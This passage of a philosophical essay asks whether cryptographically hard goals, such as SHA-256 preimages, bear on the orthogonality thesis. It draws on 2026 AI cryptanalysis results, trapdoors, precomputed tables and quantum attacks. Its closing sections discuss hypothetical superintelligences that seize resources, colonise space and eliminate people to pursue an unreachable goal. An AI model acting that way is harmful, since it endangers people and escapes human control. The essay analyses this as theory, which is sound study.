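This makes no difference at the sizes in use. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either of the two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both use n = 256. If the exponent were just log₂ n, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps at that size, but the rest of the exponent makes the number of steps enormously larger. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation than this one, though they are also far beyond practical reach.

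The algorithm's advantage appears only as n grows, but these two standards never increase n. Their stronger versions have more components, which raises k instead.

The importance of the rank became clear only after a few days. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote before the paper was out that two families of structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the attack seemed impractical. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson adds that the computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The effect on real encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether someone can reduce this dependence on the rank. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges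 faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic itself is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

The same research made unstructured lattices look safer. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes of either kind. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG counts all this as "meaningful evidence" for their security. (Separately, researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers.)

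Earlier, in April 2024, a paper claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a standard form of LWE, a problem based on unstructured lattices. Schneier (2024) wrote in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* that he was not surprised, because he thought lattice schemes had received too little analysis for anyone to be confident in them. Two readers then independently found a bug in the algorithm's ninth step and the author withdrew the claim, which shows why an unchecked attack is weak evidence that a goal is easy.

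The November announcement also led to a successful preimage search. Before the paper came out, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the title with help from the AI models Gemini and Fable, more or less by guessing every plausible title.

The hash function hadn't failed. The title has sixteen words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁶⁴ sequences of that length, far too many to try. But very few would make a sensible title for a paper on lattice cryptography, and an agent that knows the field can try those first. Intelligence helped greatly because the input was predictable, and it would not have helped if Hoskinson had hashed sixteen random words.

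### December 2026: weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate advisory, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call the same day.

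In their joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that these were the weaknesses they had found. They say the weaknesses have always existed and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, a change they had expected to take several years.

Very little else is public. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries weaken or completely break the mathematical assumptions behind the affected standards, which remain unnamed. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and their statement leaves out how much of the work the models did.

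The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods that it doesn't approve for government use, but its guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken or weakened (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST's statement names no algorithms (as summarised in Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

At least one hardness assumption behind widely used cryptography was therefore weaker than its users believed. We can't say how much weaker, so we can't yet tell from the December discoveries whether any particular goal has become achievable.

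### Goals that only looked hard

The attacks suggest that people are too quick to say that no intelligence could achieve a goal. When cryptographers call a problem hard, they are partly reporting that they haven't found an efficient way to solve it. In 2021, a critic of the orthogonality thesis could have wrongly offered "recover this SIKE key" as a goal beyond every agent, because no one had yet noticed the shortcut that already existed.

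Better ideas also improved attacks more than added hardware could. An attacker would have needed about 67 million servers in place of one to match the gain against HAWK-256. The idea had to be discovered only once, and anyone can now run Anthropic's published code against HAWK-256 without understanding it. One intelligent agent's insight can therefore make a goal easy for much less intelligent ones.

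Green also points out that the attack on HAWK required no fundamentally new mathematics, just an extension of well-known tools. Human experts could apparently have found it, so the two years of review were less thorough than they sounded. Green thinks there is a lot left for AI to find in newer areas such as lattices and error-correcting codes.

The gains are very uneven, however. The table shows how many doublings attackers have removed from several goals. The starting figures are for brute force, except for HAWK and seven-round AES, where they are for the best earlier attack.

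| Goal | Cost before | Cost after | Doublings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 collision | 2⁶⁴ | about 2¹⁸ | 46 |
| HAWK-256 secret key | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 26 |
| MD4 preimage | 2¹²⁸ | about 2¹⁰² | 26 |
| SHA-1 collision | 2⁸⁰ | about 2⁶³ | 17 |
| Seven-round AES-128 key | best earlier attack | 200 to 800 times less | 8 to 10 |
| MD5 preimage | 2¹²⁸ | about 2^123.4 | 5 |
| Full AES-128 key | 2¹²⁸ | about 2¹²⁶ | 2 |
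| SHA-256 preimage | 2²⁵⁶ | no significant saving published | 0 |

Attackers have had the least success at breaking full-strength ciphers and inverting hash functions. One reason is that a public-key scheme needs a mathematical relation between the public key and the secret one, and attackers can study that relation. A cipher or hash function needs no such relation, and its designer can add rounds until known attacks fall well short of the full number. Cryptographers had attacks on seven-round AES-128 by 2000. After 26 years of further work, the improved attack by Mythos still covers only seven rounds.

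So the attacks are a good reason to distrust premise 1 when the goal depends on a new scheme with a lot of algebraic structure, but a much weaker reason when the goal is to find a SHA-256 preimage. They don't show that every goal that looks hard has a shortcut a clever enough agent could find.

### Survival as evidence

Failed attacks are the main evidence that a cipher is strong. Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that confidence has to come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not from the absence of attacks. In Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she welcomes AI as a new way of applying that scrutiny. (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.)

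How much survival is worth depends on how likely the attackers were to succeed if a weakness existed. Let p be the probability, before anyone attacks a function, that it has a shortcut. Let d be the probability that the attackers would have found the shortcut if there was one. If they find nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of a shortcut as

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p, the prior probability that a shortcut exists, is 20%. If the attackers were thorough and d, their chance of finding an existing shortcut, is 90%, their failure reduces the probability of a shortcut to about 2%. If hardly anyone tried and d is 10%, it falls only to about 18%. HAWK's two years of review now look closer to the second case. AES and the SHA family have had far more attention for far longer, so their survival is stronger evidence against a shortcut.

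Some shortcuts might depend on mathematics that no human or present-day AI could discover. For those, d in the formula is zero, and failed attacks leave the probability unchanged. Premise 1 is about every possible agent, including those much more intelligent than any that has tried. Decades of failure by human cryptographers are good evidence that no human will invert SHA-256 soon, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence couldn't.

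Capable AI models make the evidence better because they raise d. A model that can work on a cipher for days and write a billion tokens about it might find a shortcut that people would probably have missed. If such models seriously attack SHA-256 and make no progress, that should increase our confidence more than another year of failed human attempts would. Anthropic's small gain against SHA-1 is a result of this kind, although the company describes it as preliminary.

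This works only if the rest of us know about the failed attacks. People announce successful attacks but rarely write up unsuccessful ones, so an outsider often can't tell whether a system resisted a serious attempt or nobody made one. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. That information would help us estimate d, which we otherwise mostly have to guess.

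Secrecy makes the absence of published attacks less reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the December discoveries because they affect systems in use. That is probably sensible, but it means a serious attack can exist without the public knowing what it breaks. Such secrecy isn't entirely new. Soghoian points out that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than any other US organisation, and that nobody outside the agency knows what its codebreakers have achieved since the Second World War.

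A critic who needs a hard goal can reduce the risk of an undiscovered shortcut by using more than one function. CIRG similarly recommends that real systems combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. An agent's goal could require both a preimage of one random target under SHA-256 and a preimage of another under BLAKE3, which has a different design. If each function had an independent 10% chance of having a usable shortcut, the chance that both did would be 1%. The chances aren't really independent, since a practical algorithm for all NP problems would break both functions, and adding more hash functions wouldn't prevent that.

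## Whether a hard goal is equally hard for every mind

Premise 1, that some goals are too hard for any agent to achieve efficiently, is literally false for a single target hash, because some possible agent starts with a preimage in its memory. Equally intelligent minds can also have very different chances of finding a preimage if they have different secrets, tables or machines.

### Built-in answers and the order of quantifiers

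For every target that has a preimage under a hash function, some short, fast program prints one, because the preimage can be written into the program. This doesn't make the function easy to invert. That would require a single fast program that finds preimages for most targets, and cryptographers believe that no such program exists.

Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004) compare several formal definitions of preimage resistance in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*. They say it makes no sense to fix both the function and the target in advance, because a trivial attacker would then succeed. In their definition for a single function such as SHA-1, the target is the hash of a random input chosen after the attacker is fixed, as in the definition of a one-way function.

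Simply storing answers is no better than guessing when the targets are random. A terabyte of memory holds about 2³⁵ preimages of 256 bits each, which is enough for one target in 2²²¹. An agent that stores nothing and makes 2³⁵ guesses has the same chance. Rogaway and Shrimpton count the length of a program as part of its running time, so a huge table in an attacker's program makes its running time longer.

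### Human ignorance

Finding a collision means finding any two texts with the same hash, so there is no target to draw at random. There are more texts than hashes, so at least one such pair exists, and a short program could print it. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that "collision resistant" therefore has to mean that no efficient algorithm for outputting a collision is "known to man", rather than that none exists. It is hard to build a mathematical theory on what people happen to know.

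The traditional solution is to treat the hash function as a random member of a large family, so that the attacker can't have a collision ready in advance. Rogaway finds this unappealing for SHA-1, because NIST published one function and never indicated that it had chosen that function at random.

Rogaway prefers theorems that contain explicit recipes. Many signature schemes sign the hash of a message instead of the message. For these, he gives a recipe for turning any program that forges signatures into two new programs, one that looks for collisions in the hash function and one that attacks the underlying signature scheme. If the forger does well, at least one of the new programs must do well too. So if nobody knows how to find collisions or break the underlying scheme, nobody knows how to forge the signatures.

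A critic of the orthogonality thesis could also use recipes. Rogaway cites work by Douglas Stinson that turns a method for finding preimages into a method for finding collisions. In the simplest version, an agent hashes a long random text and then looks for a preimage of the result. A typical hash has an enormous number of preimages, so the agent will almost certainly find a different text, which collides with the first. Any agent that could reliably invert SHA-256 could therefore also find collisions in it. This claim is about what an agent with a certain skill could do, and it doesn't depend on which programs exist.

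Cryptographers also distinguish between uniform and non-uniform algorithms. A uniform algorithm is one program for inputs of every length, while a non-uniform one can be a different program for each length. If a hash function can have outputs of any length, a non-uniform attacker can have a collision built in for each length, but a uniform attacker can't, because a finite program has no room for infinitely many collisions. The definition of a one-way function given earlier uses uniform algorithms. Restricting attackers to uniform algorithms doesn't help with SHA-256, which has only one output length.

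### Existence claims about agents

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. If the goal is to find an input that produces one particular hash, an agent could have that input built in. Such a goal therefore doesn't refute even the unrestricted version of the thesis, which makes no exception for hard goals.

A critic can repair the argument by choosing a different goal. Suppose an agent wants to find a preimage of every 256-bit hash that a dice-rolling machine produces next year. The designer has to finish the agent before the machine rolls the dice, so built-in answers are practically useless. If SHA-256 is as hard to invert as it seems, no agent of feasible size has more than a negligible chance of success. This goal does refute the unrestricted version.

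An agent with the answer built in can be highly intelligent. A one-line program that prints the preimage isn't, since it can do nothing else, but a superintelligence that wants the preimage could have the same text in its memory. The few dozen extra bytes wouldn't change how well it plans and predicts, so under Bostrom's definition it would be exactly as intelligent as before, and it would achieve its goal immediately. Highly intelligent agents that succeed at this goal therefore do exist, but their intelligence has nothing to do with their success. A superintelligence that had the same text and wanted only the aliens' money would do equally well.

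A great many such agents exist, but nobody can pick one out. In one of his arguments for the thesis, Yudkowsky imagines a space of minds, each specified by a million bits, so the claim "some mind has property P" has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. Suppose 256 of those bits are a guess at the preimage, and exactly one guess is right. Then 2^999,744 of the minds have the right answer, but that is only one mind in 2^256, so finding one takes as much work as finding the preimage.

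Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, propose counting the computing resources needed to find an attack as well as those needed to run it. They would ask whether a small program with limited resources could print a fast attack. This test isn't meant to exclude clever attackers. They argue that humans are rather small computers by the standards of codebreaking, and that a short program could also simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves and tries to break the cipher.

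Their proposal suggests a sensible reading of "any agent" in premise 1: any agent that some process could feasibly produce without starting with the answer. A superintelligence could qualify, but a mind that contains the right 256 bits by luck would not.

### Trapdoors and chosen targets

A trapdoor is secret information that makes a function easy to invert for whoever holds it. In a toy version of RSA, the function cubes a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. 5 cubed is 125, which leaves a remainder of 26. Raising 26 to the seventh power and taking the remainder again gives back 5. The exponent 7 is the trapdoor, and anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work it out, because 3 × 7 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1).

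In practice, RSA commonly uses a 617-digit product, and there is no publicly known practical way for an ordinary computer to find the exponent without the factors. Many bank cards contain a chip that stores such an exponent and inverts the function in a fraction of a second. The chip could therefore do better at this one goal than a superintelligence that lacks the exponent.

Strictly speaking, the superintelligence isn't missing any information, because, as Levin remarks, the product of two primes contains all the information about them. But the chip has that information in a form it can use, while the superintelligence would have to compute it.

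SHA-256 has no known trapdoor, but an agent has a similar advantage if it created the target by hashing an input it already knew. Charles Hoskinson, for example, didn't have to search for the title of Anthropic's lattice paper, because he had hashed it himself. The textbook definition of preimage resistance that Rogaway and Shrimpton quote excludes such cases, since it covers only outputs "for which a corresponding input is not known".

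*The Symbiosis between Collision and Preimage Resistance* distinguishes targets made by hashing an input from targets picked directly from the possible outputs. Someone who makes a target by hashing an input already knows a preimage. If dice determine the target's 256 bits instead, the person who sets the goal knows no more than anyone else, so dice allow a fairer comparison between minds.

### Tables made in advance

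An agent can also prepare before it knows the target. For a cipher with N possible keys, it can encrypt one message under all N keys in advance, store the results, and later look up any key in a single step. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a compromise that needs about N^(2/3) stored entries and N^(2/3) steps per target, after about N steps of preparation. It applies to any one-way function:

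1. Choose a random starting value and apply the function again and again, feeding each output back in, to make a chain of values.
2. Store only the first and last values of the chain. Do the same for many other chains.
3. When the target arrives, apply the function to it repeatedly until the result matches a stored last value.
4. Return to the start of that chain and run it forward. The value just before the target is a preimage.

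Chains sometimes merge, which wastes work. Hellman therefore uses many tables, each with a slightly altered function. For the 16-bit toy hash, 40 tables of 40 chains, each 40 steps long, would cover a little over half of all 16-bit inputs. The agent would store 1,600 pairs of values and need about 1,600 steps per target, compared with an average of 65,536 for brute force.

Hellman designed a machine to attack DES, which had 56-bit keys and was the US encryption standard before AES. The machine would have cost about $4 million and taken about a year to prepare its tables. After that, it could have found 100 keys a day for roughly $10 each, compared with $5,000 each for exhaustive search. So a rather stupid agent that inherited the tables could have found keys much more cheaply than a brilliant one without them.

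For 256-bit values, the tables would need about 2¹⁷¹ entries, nearly twenty times the number of atoms in the Earth. Preparing them would take about 2²⁵⁶ steps, as much work as searching for a single preimage by brute force.

Bernstein and Lange argue that such tables make common security claims false. Cryptographers often say that a cipher has 128-bit security if no algorithm breaks it in fewer than about 2¹²⁸ steps. But there is almost certainly an algorithm with built-in tables that breaks AES-128 in about 2⁸⁶ steps. Counting the program's length as well doesn't exclude this algorithm, since the tables have only about 2⁸⁶ entries. Making the tables takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which the definition doesn't count.

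The gap is larger for P-256, a standard elliptic curve used in digital signatures. The usual attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps per key. With a precomputed table it takes about 2⁸⁶, but making the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰. Even if an attacker used the table on a trillion keys, making it would take about 2¹³⁰ steps per key, more than attacking each key without it. Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about.

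They also show that the advantage depends on how we measure the resources used. Hardware designers often multiply a chip's area by the time it runs. A big table takes up a lot of area, which an agent could instead fill with small circuits that try keys in parallel. Unless p is extremely small, finding a K-bit key with probability p requires an area-time product of about 2^K × p with or without a table, so the table gives an agent little or no advantage.

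### More hardware

An agent that makes q guesses at an n-bit preimage succeeds with probability about q/2ⁿ, so more hardware, which allows more guesses, gives a better chance. For a 256-bit preimage, an agent that makes 2⁴⁰ guesses has a 1 in 2²¹⁶ chance, and one that makes 2⁸⁰ guesses has a 1 in 2¹⁷⁶ chance. The second agent is about a trillion times as likely to succeed, but both will almost certainly fail.

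Both agents do have the same ratio of guesses to chance of success, 2ⁿ. Levin points out more generally that an agent can always raise a randomised algorithm's chance of success by running it again with fresh coin tosses, and that the computation divided by the chance of success stays roughly constant. This ratio is a better measure of difficulty than the running time or the chance alone, because an agent can easily trade one for the other.

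Levin also describes a mindless search method that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. In effect, it picks a program at random, runs it briefly, checks whether the output is a preimage, and starts again. If there is a shortcut whose program is L bits long, the method will pick that program about once in 2^L attempts, so it is at worst about 2^L times as slow as an agent that knows the shortcut. This factor stays the same as the problem gets bigger.

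In that sense, no mind can find preimages more than a constant factor faster than a program with no understanding of the problem. But for a shortcut 1,000 bits long, the factor is around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far more than the 2²⁵⁶ tries that brute force needs. Knowing the shortcut would matter more than any other difference between the agents. Levin leaves open whether a better method could reduce the factor to some fixed number, such as 10, for large enough problems.

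### Quantum computers

Equally intelligent agents can also have different kinds of machine. Shor's algorithm allows a quantum computer to factor numbers in polynomial time by finding the length of a cycle. For example, the powers of 7 leave these remainders when divided by 33:

7, 16, 13, 25, 10, 4, 28, 31, 19, 1.

After that they repeat, so the cycle has ten steps. The remainder halfway through is 10. Subtracting 1 gives 9, which shares the factor 3 with 33, and adding 1 gives 11, the other factor. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case the agent tries another.)

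For a 2,048-bit product of two large primes, the cycle is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a huge range of exponents in one superposition, then use interference between them to find the cycle's length. A similar method solves the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent given a number and the result of raising it to that exponent. Bitcoin and many digital signatures rely on the elliptic-curve version being hard to solve.

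Nobody has built a quantum computer big enough to do this to the keys in use, but estimates of the required size have fallen quickly. The table combines figures from *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Cat qubits are a type with some built-in protection against errors.

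| Goal | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor a 2,048-bit RSA number | Superconducting qubits | about 20 million | 8 hours |
| Factor a 2,048-bit RSA number | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Factor a 2,048-bit RSA number | Atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Superconducting qubits | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Cat qubits | about 29,588 | 1 hour |
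| Break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Atoms | about 26,000 | 10 days |

The lowest qubit estimates depend on more optimistic assumptions about hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers a simpler machine with half a million superconducting qubits better understood, and probably easier to build, than designs with fewer qubits but more complicated connections. In 2003, Levin considered factoring by quantum computer "firmly rooted in science fiction". He doubted that the laws of quantum mechanics hold to the hundreds of decimal places he thought the algorithm required.

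If Levin was wrong, factoring the same number could take a few days on one machine and be hopeless on another, even if the agents using them were equally intelligent. This partly answers whether some body could make a preimage easy to find, which Bennett's argument left open. A body with a quantum computer would make it easy for multiplication, but for SHA-256 the best known quantum method, Grover's algorithm, still needs about 2¹²⁸ rounds.

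### What is equal

Suppose several agents want a preimage of the same n-bit target under a hash function, and dice determine the target after the agents already exist. Suppose also that:

- they have the same information, so that none has a trapdoor or a ready-made table that the others lack
- they have the same type of machine
- they have the same budget, which has to cover any preparation
- the function has no unknown shortcut.

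Then the best possible chance of success is the same for all agents. On ordinary computers, it is about q/2ⁿ after q evaluations of the function, so every agent needs at least about 2ⁿ evaluations per unit of success probability.

Budgets have to be equal because a quantum computer's chance of success grows with the square of the number of rounds while that chance is small. An agent that can run ten times as many rounds has a hundred times the chance, so it also uses a tenth as many rounds per unit of probability.

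The list doesn't include what an agent wants, so finding the preimage is equally hard for an agent that wants it and for one that the aliens pay to find it, as is assumed in the payment test.

Intelligence isn't on the list either, but in practice it can change an agent's circumstances. A clever agent might steal an RSA key or persuade someone to hand it over. But if someone picked a SHA-256 target by rolling dice, nobody has a preimage to steal, so the agent could only get more hardware or look for a shortcut.

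## Wanting, pursuing and achieving a goal that is out of reach

An agent can want a preimage, pursue one and achieve one, but these don't always occur together. An agent wants a preimage as a final goal if its objective rewards finding one. It pursues one if it chooses actions because they make finding one more likely. It achieves the goal if it ends up with a preimage.

Someone who hashes a holiday photo and happens to get another person's target hash has achieved that person's goal without wanting it. An agent that searches for a preimage to earn the aliens' money pursues the goal but doesn't want it for its own sake.

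An agent can also want a preimage without pursuing it. Suppose it also values paperclips, and values a preimage as much as a million of them. If a year of hashing has a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of success, that year is worth 10⁻⁵⁴ of a paperclip to the agent, so it makes paperclips instead.

A one-way function can prevent an agent from achieving its goal. This matters to the orthogonality thesis only if the thesis requires agents to achieve their goals.

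### What the thesis requires

Bostrom's version of the thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have. He adds that to "have" a set of motivations, an agent may need them to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes". A target hash on a memory chip that the agent never reads would then not count as its goal. He also writes that intelligent search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". This is a claim about pursuing a goal, not achieving it, since an agent can search well and find that even the best plan will probably fail.

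Armstrong's restricted thesis is also about having goals, but his test of intelligence is whether an agent "can effectively achieve its goals in general situations". An agent seeking a preimage can pass this test if "its goals" include intermediate ones, such as negotiating a cheap electricity contract.

Yudkowsky's basic claim is about agents "pursuing" goals. The strong form mentions success, but it requires only that an agent that wants a goal do as well as one paid to pursue it, even if both fail.

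So the thesis requires agents that can have and pursue a preimage goal. We still need to show that pursuing such a goal can involve a real attempt to achieve it.

### Ranking policies that will probably fail

Suppose an agent has ten years to find a text with a given SHA-256 hash and doesn't know where the hash came from. It scores one point for success and nothing for failure, so the expected score of a policy is its chance of success. The figures below for guessing come from the formula q/2ⁿ. The last two figures are invented, but the agent would have to make similar estimates.

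| Policy | Chance of success in ten years |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Guess on one computer, at a million tries a second | 3 in 10⁶³ |
| Acquire as much hashing power as the Bitcoin network and guess | 3 in 10⁴⁸ |
| Study the function for weaknesses | 1 in a million |
| Find someone who knows the answer | 1 in 10,000 |

The last figure assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone made the target by hashing a text and kept the text, and a 1 in 10 chance that the agent could then find that person and get the text.

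Both kinds of direct search are practically hopeless, but the agent still has good reason to prefer some policies to others. Moving from one computer to the Bitcoin network's hashing power multiplies its chance of success by about 10¹⁵, and moving from there to asking around multiplies it by more than 10⁴³. Even if the agent's chance of finding a weakness were 10⁴⁰ times smaller than the table suggests, studying the function would still give it a better chance than guessing.

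Intelligence makes a difference here. A very simple program can guess as well as anything else with the same hardware. A more intelligent agent would ask who made the hash and why before buying any computers, much as Michael DeBono found Charles Hoskinson's title by thinking about what the paper was likely to be called.

The agent can also work out whether a question is worth asking. Bostrom gives the standard measure of what information is worth, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it can choose its policy after learning the answer. Suppose the agent can either study the function or look for someone who knows the text, but not both. If it has to choose without knowing whether such a person exists, it should look for them, and its chance of success is 100 in a million. If it can find out first, it will look for the person if they exist and study the function if they don't,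 which raises its chance to about 101 in a million. It should therefore put a little effort into finding out, but not much.

An agent doesn't have to care about a chance of 3 in 10⁴⁸ to prefer some of these policies to others. If it treated every chance below one in a trillion as zero, it would see no difference between guessing and doing nothing, but it would still rank the last two policies above the others.

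Results are a poor guide to how well an agent has chosen what to try. An agent that looked for someone with the answer would fail 9,999 times out of 10,000, and an observer would almost certainly never see one that only guessed succeed. To tell which is more intelligent, the observer would usually have to look at what each agent tried.

### Partial credit

Success is much easier to see with other goals that use the same hash function. Bitcoin miners need any hash below a threshold, rather than one particular hash, and they can win again with the next block. A miner with a thousandth of the network's computing power wins about one block in a thousand, or roughly one a week. If it doubles its computing power and its rivals don't change theirs, it wins nearly twice as often.

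Small miners often join a pool, which shares its winnings among members. The pool commonly measures each member's work by counting hashes that fall below a much easier threshold. These near misses don't win a block, but they show how much computing the member has done.

The next table compares three objectives for an agent with one computer and an agent with the hashing power of the Bitcoin network, each running for ten years.

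| Objective | One computer | Bitcoin network's hashing power |
|---|---|---|
| Find a text with one given hash | 3 in 10⁶³ chance | 3 in 10⁴⁸ chance |
| Find a hash with as many leading zeros as possible | about 48 zeros | about 98 zeros |
| Find as many hashes as possible with at least 40 leading zeros | about 290 hashes | about 3 × 10¹⁷ hashes |

The three objectives differ only in their scoring rule. Each try takes the same work, and the function is equally hard to invert. If the objective is to find many hashes, the score is proportional to the number of tries, while for the longest run of zeros, each doubling of the tries adds about one zero.

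We could also give partial credit for an attempted preimage by counting how many leading bits of its output match the target. The agent with one computer would then match about 48 bits instead of scoring nothing. This would give an observer something to measure, but the near misses wouldn't help the agent find a full match.

### Goals that contradict themselves

Yudkowsky's other intractable goal, making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, differs in that no action has any chance of achieving it. Adding or removing an apple, buying computers and asking an expert would all fail. Every policy scores exactly zero, so an agent that understands the goal has no reason to prefer one to another, and doing nothing is, in a technical sense, an optimal policy even for a superintelligence.

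An agent can pursue an impossible goal intelligently if it hasn't noticed that the goal is contradictory. For about two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists. Until then, a mathematician could reasonably think some approaches were more promising than others. Similarly, Armstrong's agent that wants to disprove modus ponens can look for an inconsistency in classical logic as long as it isn't certain that there is none.

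Some preimage goals may be impossible too. Suppose the text must be exactly 256 bits long and dice determine the target. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 37% of possible targets have no preimage of that length. An agent ranks its policies by what it knows, and an agent with one of these targets couldn't tell that its goal was impossible, so it would rank them just as an agent with an achievable target would.

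### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The function's "non-trivial" zeros lie within a strip of the complex plane, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down its middle.

In a thought experiment that Bostrom popularised, and that may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI's only final goal is to settle this question. As JoshuaFox describes it in *Computronium*, the AI would convert all available mass, including any people nearby, into computronium, the most efficient computer that the matter could form.

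When people first discussed this machine, nobody knew whether it could succeed. If the hypothesis was false, the machine could in principle find a zero off the line by calculating enough zeros, though computers had already checked more than ten trillion without finding an exception. If the hypothesis was true, the machine would have needed a proof, because there are infinitely many zeros and it could never check them all. There was no guarantee that a proof existed or that anyone could find it. But more computers would help the machine look for either a proof or a counterexample, so it had a good reason to build them.

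On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. So the goal was achievable, and achieving it did not require a solar system's worth of computers. The imaginary machine would have had the same reasons for its actions even if no proof had existed.

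In August, Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but the attempt produced a new related result. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported the proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros all stay at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip.

An agent that earned a point only for settling the full hypothesis would have earned none for these results. It would still have valued them, because a theorem about where the zeros can't be may help to prove another theorem. Failed guesses at a preimage don't help in this way, though failed attempts to find a weakness in the function might.

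In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the proof. Yudkowsky says that a week earlier, forecasters still expected it in 2035. He expects the methods to generalise and "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

Developers can usually train an AI on a testable problem by rewarding the attempts that pass. This probably wouldn't work for finding preimages, even though they are extremely easy to test. With a 256-bit hash, no attempt would pass, so there would be nothing to reward. Developers could start with 20-bit hashes, where about one guess in a million succeeds, but unless the function has a shortcut, the AI would learn only to guess quickly.

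### Instrumental convergence

The machine that builds computers to study zeros illustrates what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever their final goals are. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

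All of these would help a preimage-seeker. Each extra computer adds only a tiny amount to its chance of success, but a seeker that wants nothing else has no better use for the materials. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck the count, as long as no other action had a higher expected score.

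A superintelligence might eventually collect a great many resources. Bostrom argues that space colonisation could take such an agent little effort, because it would only have to build and launch one self-copying probe. Without a ten-year deadline, a galaxy's worth of energy could meaningfully improve its chance of success in a 256-bit search. For a 512-bit target, the agent would have almost no chance even with all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, though its chance would still be higher than if it did not colonise space.

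People usually give up a hopeless goal, because they also want other things. An agent that wants only a preimage has no reason to switch to an easier goal, because it would then stop looking for one. An agent with several goals might drop this one. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to delete part of its objective if that part takes a lot of storage or processing and will hardly ever affect what the agent does. That reason is weak here, since a 256-bit target takes up only 32 bytes.

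An agent can therefore be dangerous even if its goal is out of reach. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to seize unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, including people. A preimage-seeker would too, and it may never get what it wants. But Bostrom notes that an agent with no easy way to acquire resources may not find them worth the effort, and that rivals may have taken them already. He adds that even when the theory applies, it predicts an agent's general aims better than its particular actions.

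### Is it really a goal?

A sceptic could say that something is not a goal if no action noticeably advances it. The designers may have written "find this preimage" into the machine's memory, but all the machine ever does is build computers and study hash functions, so the sceptic could equally say that it wants computers.

Accounts that tie goals to behaviour give this objection some support. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by assuming that it acts sensibly, given certain beliefs and desires. On his view, if such predictions work reliably, there is no further fact about whether it really has those beliefs and desires. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier draft remarks that we use goals to predict how wolves, cats and other apes will behave.

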